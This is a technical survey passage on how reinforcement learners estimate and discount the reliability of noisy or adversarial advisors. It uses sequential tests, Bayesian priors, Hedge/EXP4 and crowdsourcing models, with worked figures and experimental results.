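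The learner can do better if it can observe a state's reward from other states, for example when a person evaluates a situation the learner is not currently in. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, meaning that they distort what the learner observes from them (q is now a count). If the learner can reach every state, it can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With one corrupt state, three observing states are enough because at least two will show the correct reward and agree.

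A safe state works like a test question with a known answer, and a majority of sound viewpoints resembles a group of mostly honest advisors. However, the theorem requires the sound viewpoints to always be correct, which no one can expect of human advisors. Everitt and colleagues say that errors from irrational or mistaken people probably need different assumptions from sensor errors.

### Estimating how errors depend on the action

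A single value of C treats praise for the second-best action and praise for the worst as equally serious errors. In *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, He, Chen and An (2020) developed an estimator for advisors who often praise an action that is nearly right. It applies to actions that lie on a scale, such as the brightness settings of a lamp. The learner receives no environmental reward and tries to find the advisor's preferred action in each state.

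In their model, the probability of praise is highest at the preferred action and falls with distance d from it, following a bell curve. The probability of criticism rises with distance, and the advisor says nothing the rest of the time:

P("right") = μ⁺ · exp(−d²/2σ²)

P("wrong") = μ⁻ · [1 − (1−ε) · exp(−d²/2σ²)]

The parameters μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the maximum rates of praise and criticism, and σ controls how tolerant the advisor is of near misses. The constant ε = 0.01 leaves some chance of criticism even for the preferred action. With μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the probabilities are as follows:

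| Distance from preferred action | "Right" | "Wrong" | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

Advise would count the frequent praise at a distance of 1 as inconsistency. Here it is evidence that the preferred action is nearby.

After each piece of feedback, the ABLUF algorithm estimates the preferred actions by expectation-maximisation with σ fixed, averaging over the possible values of μ⁺ and μ⁻. It then holds these estimates fixed and adjusts σ slightly to bring the predicted feedback closer to the observed feedback. For example, if people praise a certain action 50% of the time and the preferred action 90%, the bell curve should have a height of about 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 at that action's distance from the preferred one.

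He and colleagues tested ABLUF with people in two experiments of 40 participants each. In one, participants trained a virtual dog to catch rats by choosing one of six points along an edge. ABLUF needed fewer steps than two other methods, caught more rats per step and came closer to the best policy. One of the two was ISABL, an earlier Bayesian method that also interprets silence but assumes only the best action deserves praise. ISABL's error rate was fixed at 0.1.

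In the other experiment, participants taught a system which of ten light levels they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. They also tried setting the light directly. UCB, the remaining method in both experiments, treats feedback as a reward and tries actions that seem good or whose value is still uncertain.

| Method | Average steps per situation | Total squared distance from preferred level |
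|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 5.96 | 13.33 |
| Setting the light directly | 7.85 | 17.75 |
| ISABL | 8.21 | 23.22 |
| UCB | 14.72 | 40.48 |

ABLUF did better than letting people choose the light level themselves, apparently because people had to compare similar levels and tended to overshoot, going from too bright to very dark. Both experiments show that the whole method works with real feedback, but they can't show whether its estimates of σ were accurate, because the participants' true σ is unknown.

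He and colleagues tested this with simulated advisors whose σ was known, and report accurate estimates in most settings, with two exceptions. In the easiest task, with two states and three actions, the learner found the right actions before it had received enough feedback to estimate σ. In a harder one, with four states and nine actions, 15 steps per state were too few to find the preferred actions, and these errors pushed the estimate of σ in the wrong direction. Yamagata and colleagues' method has the same circularity. ABLUF did better than learners with a wrong fixed σ but worse than a learner given the true σ.

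ABLUF also beat ISABL and UCB when the simulated advisors did not follow the bell curve. He and colleagues generated the feedback probabilities at random, requiring only that the best action in each state be the most likely to receive praise and the least likely to receive criticism. They call this condition mild, and for most advisors it probably is. But it rules out the reversed buttons, which would make the best action the most likely to receive criticism. Without environmental reward, ABLUF would have no way to detect that mistake.

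## How many labels it takes to discount an unreliable advisor

An estimate of C may reach the right value too late, after the learner has followed bad advice for most of its training. How long the learner takes to discount an advisor depends mainly on how far the advisor's accuracy falls below what the learner assumes and how often the independent check is right.

### Testing one label at a time

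Suppose a learner estimates its advisor's C at 0.8, but the advisor is guessing, and an independent check marks every label correct or incorrect. A sequential test, a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares the two possibilities after each label and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The learner keeps a score that starts at 0. A correct label has a probability of 0.8 if C is 0.8 and 0.5 if the advisor is guessing, so it adds ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. An incorrect label has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, so it subtracts 0.92.

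The learner accepts the claim when the score reaches ln 19, or 2.94, and rejects it when the score falls to −2.94. These limits correspond to odds of 19 to 1 and keep each kind of error to about 5%. Four incorrect labels in a row are enough to reject the claim, and seven correct ones to accept it.

When the advisor is guessing, the two steps are equally likely and the score falls by an average of 0.223 per label. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true accuracy and the claimed one. It measures how much evidence a typical label provides against a false claim. For a true accuracy p and a claimed accuracy q,

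D = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q))

The score ends at −2.94 in about 95% of runs and at 2.94 in the other 5%, so its average fall is 2.65. Dividing that by the D of 0.223 gives about 12 labels. If the claimed C is 0.55, D is only 0.005 and the learner needs about 530 labels.

These counts assume a perfect check. Suppose the check is right only 70% of the time and its errors are independent of the advisor's. An advisor with a C of 0.8 passes the check with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62, while a guessing advisor still passes half the time. The learner now has to distinguish 0.62 from 0.5, so it needs about 89 labels instead of 12.

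| Claim to reject when the advisor is guessing | Perfect check | Check right 70% of the time | Check right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.9 | 5 | 49 | 200 |
| C = 0.8 | 12 | 89 | 365 |
| C = 0.6 | 130 | 830 | 3,300 |
| C = 0.55 | 530 | 3,300 | 13,000 |

All the figures in the table are averages calculated from the formula, not experimental results. A single test of the 0.8 claim can end after four labels or take more than thirty. The smallest figures are slightly too low, because the last label usually carries the score past the limit.

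Li and colleagues allowed their pole-balancing learner 1,000 labels in total. With a check that is right 70% of the time, that would be enough to detect that an advisor who claims an accuracy of 0.8 is guessing, but not enough if the advisor claims 0.55.

Failing to reject a C of 0.55 does little harm by itself, because each label carries little weight at that value. Knowing which side of 0.5 the advisor is on matters more. Rejecting a C of 0.55 when the true value is 0.45 takes about 130 checked labels, or 830 if the check is right 70% of the time.

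The number of moves can be much larger than the number of checked labels. If the advisor comments on one move in five and the learner can check one label in ten, 12 checked labels take 600 moves and 89 take 4,450. If the advisor never changes its answer for a move, repeated labels on that move count as only one test.

### The drag of a confident prior

A learner that estimates C with a Beta distribution also needs enough labels to outweigh its prior. A Beta(8, 2) prior carries the weight of ten earlier labels, and Erskine and colleagues' Beta(90, 10) carries the weight of a hundred. The table shows the estimate for a guessing advisor when exactly half of the checked labels are correct.

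| Checked labels | Starting from Beta(8, 2) | Starting from Beta(90, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 700 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

If an advisor's labels are right only half the time, the gap between the learner's estimate of the advisor's accuracy and 0.5 halves once the learner has checked as many labels as the prior counts for. An estimate that starts at 0.8 would then be 0.65. At that estimate, Advise still gives each label 45% of the weight it would have at 0.8, even though the labels carry no information.

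In the sequential test, a prior adds a fixed delay. If the learner begins with odds of 9 to 1 that C is 0.8, it must check about ten more of a guessing advisor's labels to cancel those odds. If it begins certain of its advisor, no number of checks is enough. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) describes how a Bayesian learner can fail if it fully trusts an imperfect or adversarial advisor, and proposes having the learner infer how much to trust its advisor.

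### Letting trust fall with time

Many systems reduce the advisor's influence without testing the advisor. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) trained a TAMER model of a person's feedback, then used it to guide a reinforcement learner. They tried eight ways of combining the two to drive a weak car up a hill. In three of them, including action biasing and control sharing, they multiplied the model's influence by 0.98 after every episode, regardless of the evidence. They did this because the influence has to disappear eventually for the optimal policy to stay the same.

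At this rate the influence halves every 34 episodes and falls to 1% after about 228. In control sharing, the model chooses every action at first, and its choices over the whole run add up to about 50 full episodes, even if the advisor is useless.

A good advisor loses influence just as quickly, but the learner keeps what it learned from the advice. By the last 100 of the 500 episodes, the multiplier was below 0.0004, yet several of the combined learners still did better than the unaided one. Most of those also beat an unaided learner that trained for twice as long.

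All three methods with decaying influence beat the unaided learner on both total reward and final performance, and the four worst methods had no decay. This only suggests that decay helps, because the methods also differed in where they used the feedback, and Knox and Stone did not test the same method with and without decay. The experiment also doesn't show how well decay works with a bad advisor, because the feedback models came from two trainers, one typical and one the best of 19.

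A fixed schedule cannot adjust if the advisor improves or gets worse. Knox and Stone's 2012 system raises the trainer's influence again in states where training resumes. Each training step can add 0.2 to a measure of recent training that is capped at 1, so five steps in closely matching states can restore full influence. A trainer can therefore return later to correct a new fault, but one who has become careless also keeps full influence by continuing to give feedback.

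### Confidence and agreement

Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, tried two other rules on a deep Q-network that had to find an object in a copy of the game Minecraft. A simulated advisor suggested actions. The first rule uses the network's loss l, which measures how far its predicted Q-values are from their training targets. The probability of listening to the advisor is

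p = 1 / (1 − ln √(l/l_max))

where l_max is the highest loss so far. The learner always listens when the loss is at its maximum. Its interest then declines slowly, to 46% when the loss has fallen to a tenth of the maximum and 30% when it has fallen to a hundredth.

This formula has no term for the advisor, so good and bad advisors lose influence equally fast. A change in an advisor's accuracy matters only if it affects the loss. A low loss also doesn't guarantee a good policy. A network can accurately predict the results of a poor route it always takes, and then ignore an advisor who knows a better one.

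The second rule raises the probability of listening when the advisor and the network choose the same action, and lowers it when they differ. As printed, the formula takes the larger of 1 and the previous probability after an agreement, which would restore full trust after a single match. Lin and colleagues presumably meant the smaller. If so, when the probability is above 0.5, each agreement raises it by about 0.3% and each disagreement lowers it by the same amount. Below 0.5, an agreement raises it by 0.5% and a disagreement lowers it by only 0.1%.

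These steps are so small that it would take about 230 disagreements in a row to reduce the probability from 1 to 0.5. An advisor who names one of four actions at random will agree with the network a quarter of the time, so the same fall would take about 460 comparisons. The probability would then stay near 0.5, because it falls further only if the advisor and the network agree less than about one time in six.

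Agreement is also a poor test early in training. If the network still chooses among the four actions at random, a perfect advisor agrees with it a quarter of the time, as often as one who guesses. Once the network has a good policy, the rule can detect an advisor who gets worse or recovers.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the agreement rule slightly slowed learning when the advisor was perfect. As the advisor became less accurate, the rule seemed to cancel the benefit of the advice, and they called the rule's value unclear. With an advisor that was right 50% of the time, the learner performed about as well as it did without advice. They averaged 20 training sessions per condition, and a few sessions that ran out of time could pull an average down sharply. The learner acted entirely at random for its first 600 episodes without consulting the advisor, which limited the harm that early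 bad advice could do.

### When the advisor changes

An estimate of C based on counting checked labels responds to the evidence, but it changes more slowly as the record grows. Suppose an advisor has a C of 0.8 for 200 labels, then gets tired and starts guessing. With a weak prior, the estimate takes about another 200 labels to fall to 0.65.

The learner can instead give old labels less weight, for example by multiplying their counts by 0.98 each time a new one arrives. The estimate then falls to 0.65 after 34 labels, regardless of how long the advisor was good. But the estimate never becomes more precise than a plain average of about 99 labels. Telling a C of 0.55 from guessing takes about 530 labels, so this learner can never do it reliably.

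The running estimate of C in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* also has a decay factor of 0.98. The simulated advisors had constant accuracy, so the experiments do not show how well the factor handles changes in accuracy.

### What Hedge and EXP4 guarantee

The sequential test relies on independent errors at a constant rate. Hedge, a standard algorithm for choosing among advisors, needs neither assumption. It gives each of N advisors a weight, initially equal, and in each round follows one with probability proportional to its weight. Afterwards it finds out how every advisor would have done and updates all the weights:

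w ← w · exp(−η · loss)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, each mistake divides an advisor's weight by exp(η). When η is 1.39, this factor is 4, the same as for one label in Advise when C is 0.8.

The guarantee concerns regret, which here means the learner's expected mistakes minus those of the best single advisor over the whole run. With η set to √(8 ln N / T) for a run of T rounds, regret is at most

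√(T ln N / 2)

A learner with one advisor can use Hedge by treating its own policy as a second advisor. For 1,000 rounds, the learning rate η is about 0.074, and the learner can expect to make at most 19 more mistakes than the better of the two. This holds even if an adversary chooses when each is wrong.

This caution makes discounting slow. If one source is right 80% of the time and the other guesses, Hedge at this setting takes about 130 rounds to favour the better one by 19 to 1. The sequential test reaches the same odds in about a tenth as many rounds because it relies on much stronger assumptions about the errors.

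Hedge requires every advisor's loss, but a reinforcement learner usually sees only the result of the action it took. EXP4 can work from that result alone. Each advisor gives a probability for every action, and the learner averages these using the advisors' weights and draws an action from the averaged probabilities. It then divides the observed loss by the probability of having taken that action and counts the other actions' losses as zero. If an action has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 1, its estimated loss is 10 when it is taken and 0 otherwise, which is correct on average but very noisy. Each advisor's estimated loss is the probability it gave the chosen action times that action's estimated loss, and the weights change as in Hedge. A later version, EXP4-IX, adds a small constant to the divisor to limit the noise.

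For K actions, N advisors and T rounds, EXP4-IX has a regret bound that grows as √(KT ln N). With 8 actions, 16 advisors and 10 rounds, this comes to about 15. The learner could lose at most 10 points, so the bound isn't useful for such short runs.

Neither algorithm's bound determines when a particular advisor will lose its weight. The weight isn't an estimate of C, because an advisor who is nearly as good as the best one can still end up with a weight near zero. If every advisor is poor, the learner can be equally poor and still satisfy the bound. The bounds compare the learner with the best single advisor over the whole run, even if one advisor is best early on and another later. In Hedge, an advisor who beats guessing by 30 percentage points for 500 rounds, then falls 30 points below it, needs another 500 rounds to lose its lead over an advisor who guesses. The bounds also compare results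 on the same sequence of decisions. In reinforcement learning, one wrong action can lead to states that a better advisor would have avoided, and the bounds don't account for this.

### Biased groups of advisors

In *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested EXP4-IX with simulated advisors ranging from nearly perfect to systematically wrong. Each advisor predicted the reward of every option, and the learner saw only the reward of the option it picked. EXP4-IX gave a near-zero weight to advisors who were worse than chance, which wastes the information in their mistakes. Adding an inverted copy of each advisor recovers this information but slows learning when all the original advisors are better than chance.

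Abels and colleagues' method, Meta-CMAB, combines the advisors' predictions instead of searching for the best advisor. It learns a weight, which can be negative, for each advisor. The best version also explores more when the advisors agree or disagree in unusual ways, and it was already ahead of the other methods after 10 decisions. On average, the Meta-CMAB methods overtook the best single advisor after about 100 decisions. They failed to learn only when every advisor was guessing.

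The experiments also used answers from real people, with four advisors in each trial. Meta-CMAB did best at judging whether smiles were genuine and whether web pages were relevant to a topic. Those two datasets often lacked the correct answer, so a fifth person's answer was used instead. This made the learner's check imperfect, and some answers counted as correct may have been mistakes that the advisors and the fifth person shared.

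A simple average did best on the third task, which was to pick the strongest emotion in a picture. The advisors were similar to one another and better than chance, and each group had only about 20 rounds. Even with a perfect check, it takes about 94 labels to reject a claimed accuracy of 0.8 for an advisor whose true accuracy is 0.7, so equal weights are a sensible choice with this little data.

### The trap of selective checking

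A learner that stops following an advisor may also stop finding out whether the advisor is right. Suppose the learner starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, can check advice only by following it, and permanently drops an advisor once its estimate of C falls below 0.5. It will then drop an advisor if incorrect answers ever outnumber correct ones. For an advisor with a true C of 0.8, the probability of this is 25%, and most of these cases result from a mistake on the first piece of advice.

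A confident prior such as Beta(8, 2) makes the learner less likely to drop a good advisor. Incorrect answers would have to outnumber correct ones by seven before the learner dropped the advisor, which would happen to a good advisor about once in 16,000 cases. The same prior makes the learner slow to drop an advisor that guesses. However, the learner gets evidence about an advisor only by following it, so it can correct this mistake more easily than the mistake of ignoring a good advisor.

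The problem is worst for action advice, because the learner cannot see the result of a suggested move it did not make. With right-or-wrong labels, it can keep comparing them with later rewards even after it stops using them, but the labels also affect which moves it tries. The robot with the reversed buttons tried the move into the goal only about once in forty visits. If that move were its only check on the labels, collecting the four incorrect labels needed to reject a C of 0.8 would take about 160 visits.

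Knox and Stone found a related effect of following advice. If all Q-values start too high, trying an action lowers its value. The learner tries the recommended actions first, so they soon look worse than the others, and it has to try the others to discover that they are overvalued. Most of the combined methods worked better when the Q-values started low.

Meta-MAB, one of the methods Abels and colleagues compared, relies on this kind of selective evidence. It follows one advisor per round and updates only its estimate of that advisor, so it doesn't need to consult the others. But it performed almost at random in short runs, converged more slowly than EXP4-IX and got worse as the number of advisors grew. Its regret bound grows as √(TN ln T) for T rounds and N advisors. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for 1,000 rounds, 128 advisors and four actions is about 940, compared with 139 for EXP4-IX.

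One remedy is for the learner to keep checking a distrusted advisor occasionally, for example by following its advice on 5% of the moves it comments on. It takes about 14 checked answers to tell an advisor with an accuracy of 0.8 from one that is guessing. If the advisor's accuracy recovers to 0.8, the learner will therefore need about 280 moves with advice to detect the change. The other 95% of the advice can do no harm in the meantime because the learner ignores it.

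*Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, by Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, uses a more adaptive remedy. The advice is a set of restrictions that may be wrong, such as a rule that film recommendations must include several genres. Each restriction has its own learner, and the system runs the learner with the highest sum of average reward and an exploration bonus. The bonus shrinks as a learner is used, so rarely used learners get another chance. All the learners can train on the shared data, so a learner can improve even when it is not in use.

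Mu and colleagues note that this rule can be slow to favour the better learners, so they also eliminate some. A learner can be removed once its values have stopped changing and another learner has earned more on average, but only if a less restricted learner remains, so that every policy the removed learner allowed is still available. In four simulated tasks, including film recommendation and HIV treatment, the full method learned good policies faster than the alternatives.

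### What experiments have measured

Published experiments rarely report discounting times to compare with the calculated ones. Lin and colleagues give learning curves, request rates and final performance, but not the number of suggestions needed to discount a bad advisor. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* plots the estimates of C for eight advisors as they converge, but does not count the labels. Abels and colleagues come closer by reporting results at different run lengths, but these show how soon the whole system performs well, not how soon it discounts a particular advisor.

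The more recent *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) also reports where trust ends up rather than how many comparisons it takes to get there. Its method trains a reward model on pairwise preferences while learning a trust value for each advisor, which can be positive, near zero or negative. In synthetic tests where most advisors were reliable, the method found the correct direction of preference in about 99% of settings.

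A single number would probably be hard to give, because under the training rule each comparison changes an advisor's trust by an amount that depends on the gap between the two options' predicted rewards. The reward model starts out predicting no gaps, so at first trust barely changes for any advisor, however bad their answers. With trust at 1, an answer that contradicts a predicted gap of 2 pushes trust down about 34 times as hard as one that contradicts a gap of 0.1.

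## Estimating the reliability of several advisors

When several advisors label the same moves, a learner can use each one as a check on the others and estimate their accuracy before it has earned much reward. Let w = 2C − 1, so that w is 1 for a perfect advisor, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Two advisors i and j agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, and equally likely on good moves and bad ones, the probability of this is

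P(agree) = (1 + wᵢwⱼ)/2

### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose Ana has a C of 0.9, Ben 0.8 and Dee 0.6, so their values of w are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The learner is not given these numbers, but it can count how often each pair of advisors agrees. Doubling a pair's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their w values.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Product of w |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.74 | 0.48 |
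| Ana and Dee | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Ben and Dee | 0.56 | 0.12 |

To isolate Ana, the learner multiplies the two products that include her and divides by the one that does not:

w² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

Her w is therefore 0.8 and her C is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.36 for Ben and 0.04 for Dee, which recovers their C values of 0.8 and 0.6.

The square root can also be negative, so advisors with C values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce exactly the same agreement rates as advisors with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The ambiguity between C and 1−C therefore remains, but it now applies to the whole group at once. If only Dee had reversed buttons, she would disagree with Ana and Ben more often than not, and the learner could detect that she differed from them.

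Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that agreement determines every advisor's accuracy if at least three advisors do better or worse than chance and the values of w add up to more than zero. Two advisors are not enough, because Ana and Ben's agreement rate of 0.74 would also fit a perfect advisor paired with one whose C is 0.74.

Estimating an advisor's C from agreement with other advisors is noisier than checking the labels against known answers. With three advisors at 0.8 who all label the same moves, the learner needs about 2.3 times as many labels to estimate one advisor's C equally well. To estimate Ana's C in the example, it needs about 26 times as many, because Dee's labels are so close to random. The learner can also measure agreement only on moves that both advisors label. If each advisor comments on a fifth of the moves, any two of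 them comment together on only one move in 25.

A learner can still detect a bad advisor quickly by checking its labels against those of a good group. In the sequential test from the previous section, a learner with a perfect check needed about 12 labels to reject a claimed C of 0.8 when the advisor was guessing. If the learner can only check against one other advisor, known to have a C of 0.8, it needs about 38 labels. Checking against the majority of five such advisors, which is right 94% of the time, reduces this to about 16.

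### Dawid and Skene's method

Statisticians studied this problem long before reinforcement learning researchers did. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true responses from the answers several clinicians recorded. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, their model assumes that the clinicians' errors are independent given the true answer. It gives each clinician a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each recorded answer for each true answer.

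Dawid and Skene fitted the model with expectation-maximisation, a method Yamagata and colleagues later used for a single advisor. With several advisors, the first guess at the true answers can come from the advisors themselves, for example by majority vote, instead of from the learner's policy.

The confusion matrix matters when good and bad moves are not equally common. Three advisors who answer "wrong" to everything always agree, so the simple agreement formula would rate them all as perfect. A confusion matrix can show that they answer "wrong" as often for good moves as for bad ones, so their answers carry no information.

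The estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate. Bonald and Combes note that Dawid and Skene admitted they did not know how accurate their method was, and later work found that the result depends heavily on the starting guess. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states that the joint answers of three annotators are enough to identify the model under mild conditions, but only up to a relabelling of the answers. With right-or-wrong labels, this relabelling swaps the two labels and so reverses every annotator at once.

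### Eight advisors in Pac-Man

Once a learner has an estimate of C for each advisor, it can combine their labels by extending the Advise formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* multiplies the feedback policies of all N advisors, which simplifies to

π_F(s,a) ∝ (C₁/(1−C₁))^Δ₁(s,a) × … × (C_N/(1−C_N))^Δ_N(s,a)

Suppose Ana labels a move "right" while Ben and Dee label it "wrong". Ana's label multiplies the move's odds by 9, and the other two divide them by 4 and by 1.5. The move ends up favoured by 1.5 to 1 over one with no labels, although a majority vote would have rejected it. Bonald and Combes prove that these log-odds weights give the most accurate vote on yes-or-no questions when C is known. For this group, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time and the majority vote 87.6%. The weighted vote is no more accurate than Ana alone, because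 her weight exceeds the other two combined, but the extra labels help the learner judge how confident to be. When all three agree, they are right 98% of the time.

Learners that estimated a separate C for each of eight advisors, whose true values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, beat learners that assumed C = 0.8 for all of them. Each advisor commented on a fifth of the moves (L = 0.2), so a move received 1.6 labels on average. All eight estimates converged to the true values.

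If the values were evenly spaced, the group supplied about 2.4 times as much evidence per move as its best member alone. Advisors with a C below 0.5 contributed 29% of that evidence. The learner can use their advice because it gives these advisors negative weight, as Hosseini and colleagues do.

The learner ran the single-advisor algorithm separately for each advisor, comparing that advisor's labels with the policy learned from reward. It did not use agreement between advisors to estimate their reliability, so eight advisors could agree on every move without raising one another's estimates. This protects the learner from a group that shares the same mistake, but it also makes the estimates poor until the learner has useful experience of reward.

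The paper suggests that people managing such a system could use the estimates to find problems. A low estimate may point to a poor advisor or to a badly designed reward. If most advisors agree with one another but not with the learner, the reward is worth checking.

### Asking about uncertain moves

Erskine and colleagues pool the advisors' labels before judging any one advisor. They use variational inference, which approximates a complicated joint probability distribution by several simpler ones. Here there is a distribution over the best action in each state and a Beta distribution over each advisor's C. The algorithm starts from the learner's own policy and alternates between two updates:

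1. It updates each advisor's Beta distribution with the fractional label counts described earlier, using the current beliefs about the best actions.
2. It recalculates the beliefs about the best actions by combining the learner's own policy with everyone's weighted labels.

The learner therefore judges each advisor against the reward and the other advisors together. The Beta(90, 10) prior helps it determine whether the advisors as a group are mostly right or mostly wrong, but makes it slow to recognise an individual advisor who is mostly wrong. Even if the learner knew whether each label was correct, its estimate for an advisor with a C of 0.3 would fall below 0.5 only after 200 labels.

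Erskine and colleagues expected that representing uncertainty about C would make the learner more robust when labels are scarce. The weight of a label does not work that way. For a Beta(a, b) distribution with whole-number parameters and a larger than b, it is

1/b + 1/(b+1) + … + 1/(a−1)

This gives 1.59 for Beta(8, 2) and 1.41 for Beta(80, 20). Both have a mean of 0.8, for which the log-odds weight is 1.39. The learner therefore gives more weight to the advisor it knows less about. With the prior used in the experiments, the difference is small.

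The other new element is the choice of questions. After an episode, the learner looks back at the moves it made and asks about those it is most unsure of. For each one, it calculates the probability p that the move was the best of the N available, then rescales it:

p′ = p / (p + (1−p)/(N−1))

The uncertainty is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability p′. With four moves and no information, p is 0.25, which the rescaling turns into a p′ of 0.5, where entropy is highest. A move with a p of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

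The experimenters compared this method with a learner that received feedback on randomly chosen moves and one that received no feedback. The grid worlds had four simulated advisors, with C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the results are averages over 50 trials of 1,000 episodes. In the blood-glucose task, the learner chose insulin doses in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. This task had five advisors, with C values from 0.3 to 0.9, and five runs of 2,000 episodes for each virtual patient.

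| Task | Measure | No feedback | Random questions | Uncertain moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Area under learning curve | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | Area under learning curve | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | Area under learning curve | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | Area under learning curve | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | Area under learning curve | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
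| Frozen Lake, maze | Area under learning curve | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Blood glucose, child | % of time in healthy range | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Blood glucose, adolescent | % of time in healthy range | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Blood glucose, adult | % of time in healthy range | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having feedback at all. Choosing questions by uncertainty added almost nothing in Taxi, where the learner drives passengers around a grid, or on the easy Frozen Lake map. It helped most in the maze, where the learner must pass through particular squares to reach the goal. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many routes are good, the learner may be uncertain simply because several actions are acceptable, so it learns little from an answer.

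These tests do not show how much the reliability estimates helped, because none of them included a learner that asked the same questions but trusted all the advisors equally. The team made that comparison in Pac-Man, but with only one advisor at a time. They also note that real people may have biases that their simulated advisors lacked.

### Checking recommendations against reward

In *Should I Trust You?*, Love, Ajoodha and Rosman use reward to judge several advisors who recommend actions. Their method, CLUE, applies to single-step decisions, in which the learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward that depends only on that situation and action. The learner therefore never has to work out which of many actions earned the reward, which is a major difficulty in longer tasks.

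Advisors comment after the learner has acted, and the learner stores their recommendations for the next time it meets the same situation. It counts a recommendation as correct if the named action has the highest estimated reward so far. The estimate of each advisor's reliability starts from Beta(1, 1), so after n recommendations, with x counted as correct, it is (x+1)/(n+2). The learner uses Bayes' rule to find the action most likely to be best. If the probability that this action is best is below a threshold, the learner ignores the advice. Otherwise, it takes the action with that probability and follows its own policy the rest of the time.

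With eight possible actions, agreement between mediocre advisors can be strong evidence, because two independent advisors would rarely pick the same wrong action. Suppose one advisor with an accuracy of 0.75 recommends the first action, and two with an accuracy of 0.5 both recommend the second. If each advisor's errors are spread evenly over the seven wrong actions, the second action has a 64% chance of being best and the first has a 28% chance.

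The formula in *Should I Trust You?* does not divide the probability of error among the seven wrong actions, so advice from an advisor who is right half the time would be worthless. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes the errors as evenly spread. The later *Harnessing the wisdom of an unreliable crowd for autonomous decision making*, by Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, includes the division. Its method also gives recent recommendations more weight and follows advice only when the learner would otherwise be exploring, so the learner can eventually outperform its advisors.

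Love and colleagues tested the original version in 100 randomly generated environments, each with 1,024 situations and eight actions, for 80,000 decisions. With one perfect advisor, CLUE learned faster than a learner with no advisor but more slowly than one that followed all advice. With an advisor who was always wrong, the learner that followed all advice never found a good policy, while CLUE did about as well as the learner with no advisor.

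They then used a panel of seven advisors of mixed reliability. CLUE learned faster with this panel than with the single perfect advisor. It ranked all seven correctly, but its final estimates of their reliability were too close to the middle of the range.

| True accuracy | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.82 |

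The design of the simulation probably contributed to this. Advisors gave advice only when the learner was doing badly, which is also when it was worst at judging advice. Once it improved, it received few new recommendations that could correct its early judgments. The learner also never re-evaluated old advice using its better knowledge, although it could have done so without any extra work from the advisors.

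### Building trust without reward

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) deals with tasks in which reward is too rare to check the advisors against. The learner asks a group of advisors whether an action was the best one, combines their answers into a single verdict, and uses the verdict as its reward. It then raises its trust in the advisors who agreed with the verdict and lowers its trust in those who did not.

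An advisor's trust score is (α+1)/(α+β+2), where α and β are the evidence for and against the advisor. This is the mean of a Beta distribution that starts from Beta(1, 1), so every advisor begins at 0.5. At that value the Bayesian product rule gives every label a weight of zero, so the rule alone could never produce a decision. Guo and colleagues therefore combine it with a vote weighted by trust. The vote alone determines the result at first, and the Bayesian rule replaces it as evidence accumulates.

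Suppose five new advisors judge a move, and four say "right" while one says "wrong". The vote gives "right" a probability of 0.8 and "wrong" 0.2. The difference, 0.6, is both the learner's confidence in the verdict and the amount of evidence it counts for or against each advisor. Trust in the four rises to 0.62, and trust in the fifth falls to 0.38. If only the fifth was correct, the learner has started to trust the wrong advisors. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that more than half the advisors are better than chance.

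In the first experiment, 50 simulated advisors answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each advisor answered about 100 of them, so the learner had roughly five answers per question. The experimenters varied the advisors' average accuracy from 0.51 to 1 and how much the advisors differed. The blended method was the most accurate in almost every condition. Plain voting did slightly better when all the advisors were equally accurate and their accuracy was below about 0.75, since there were no differences between advisors to learn and the trust scores only added noise.

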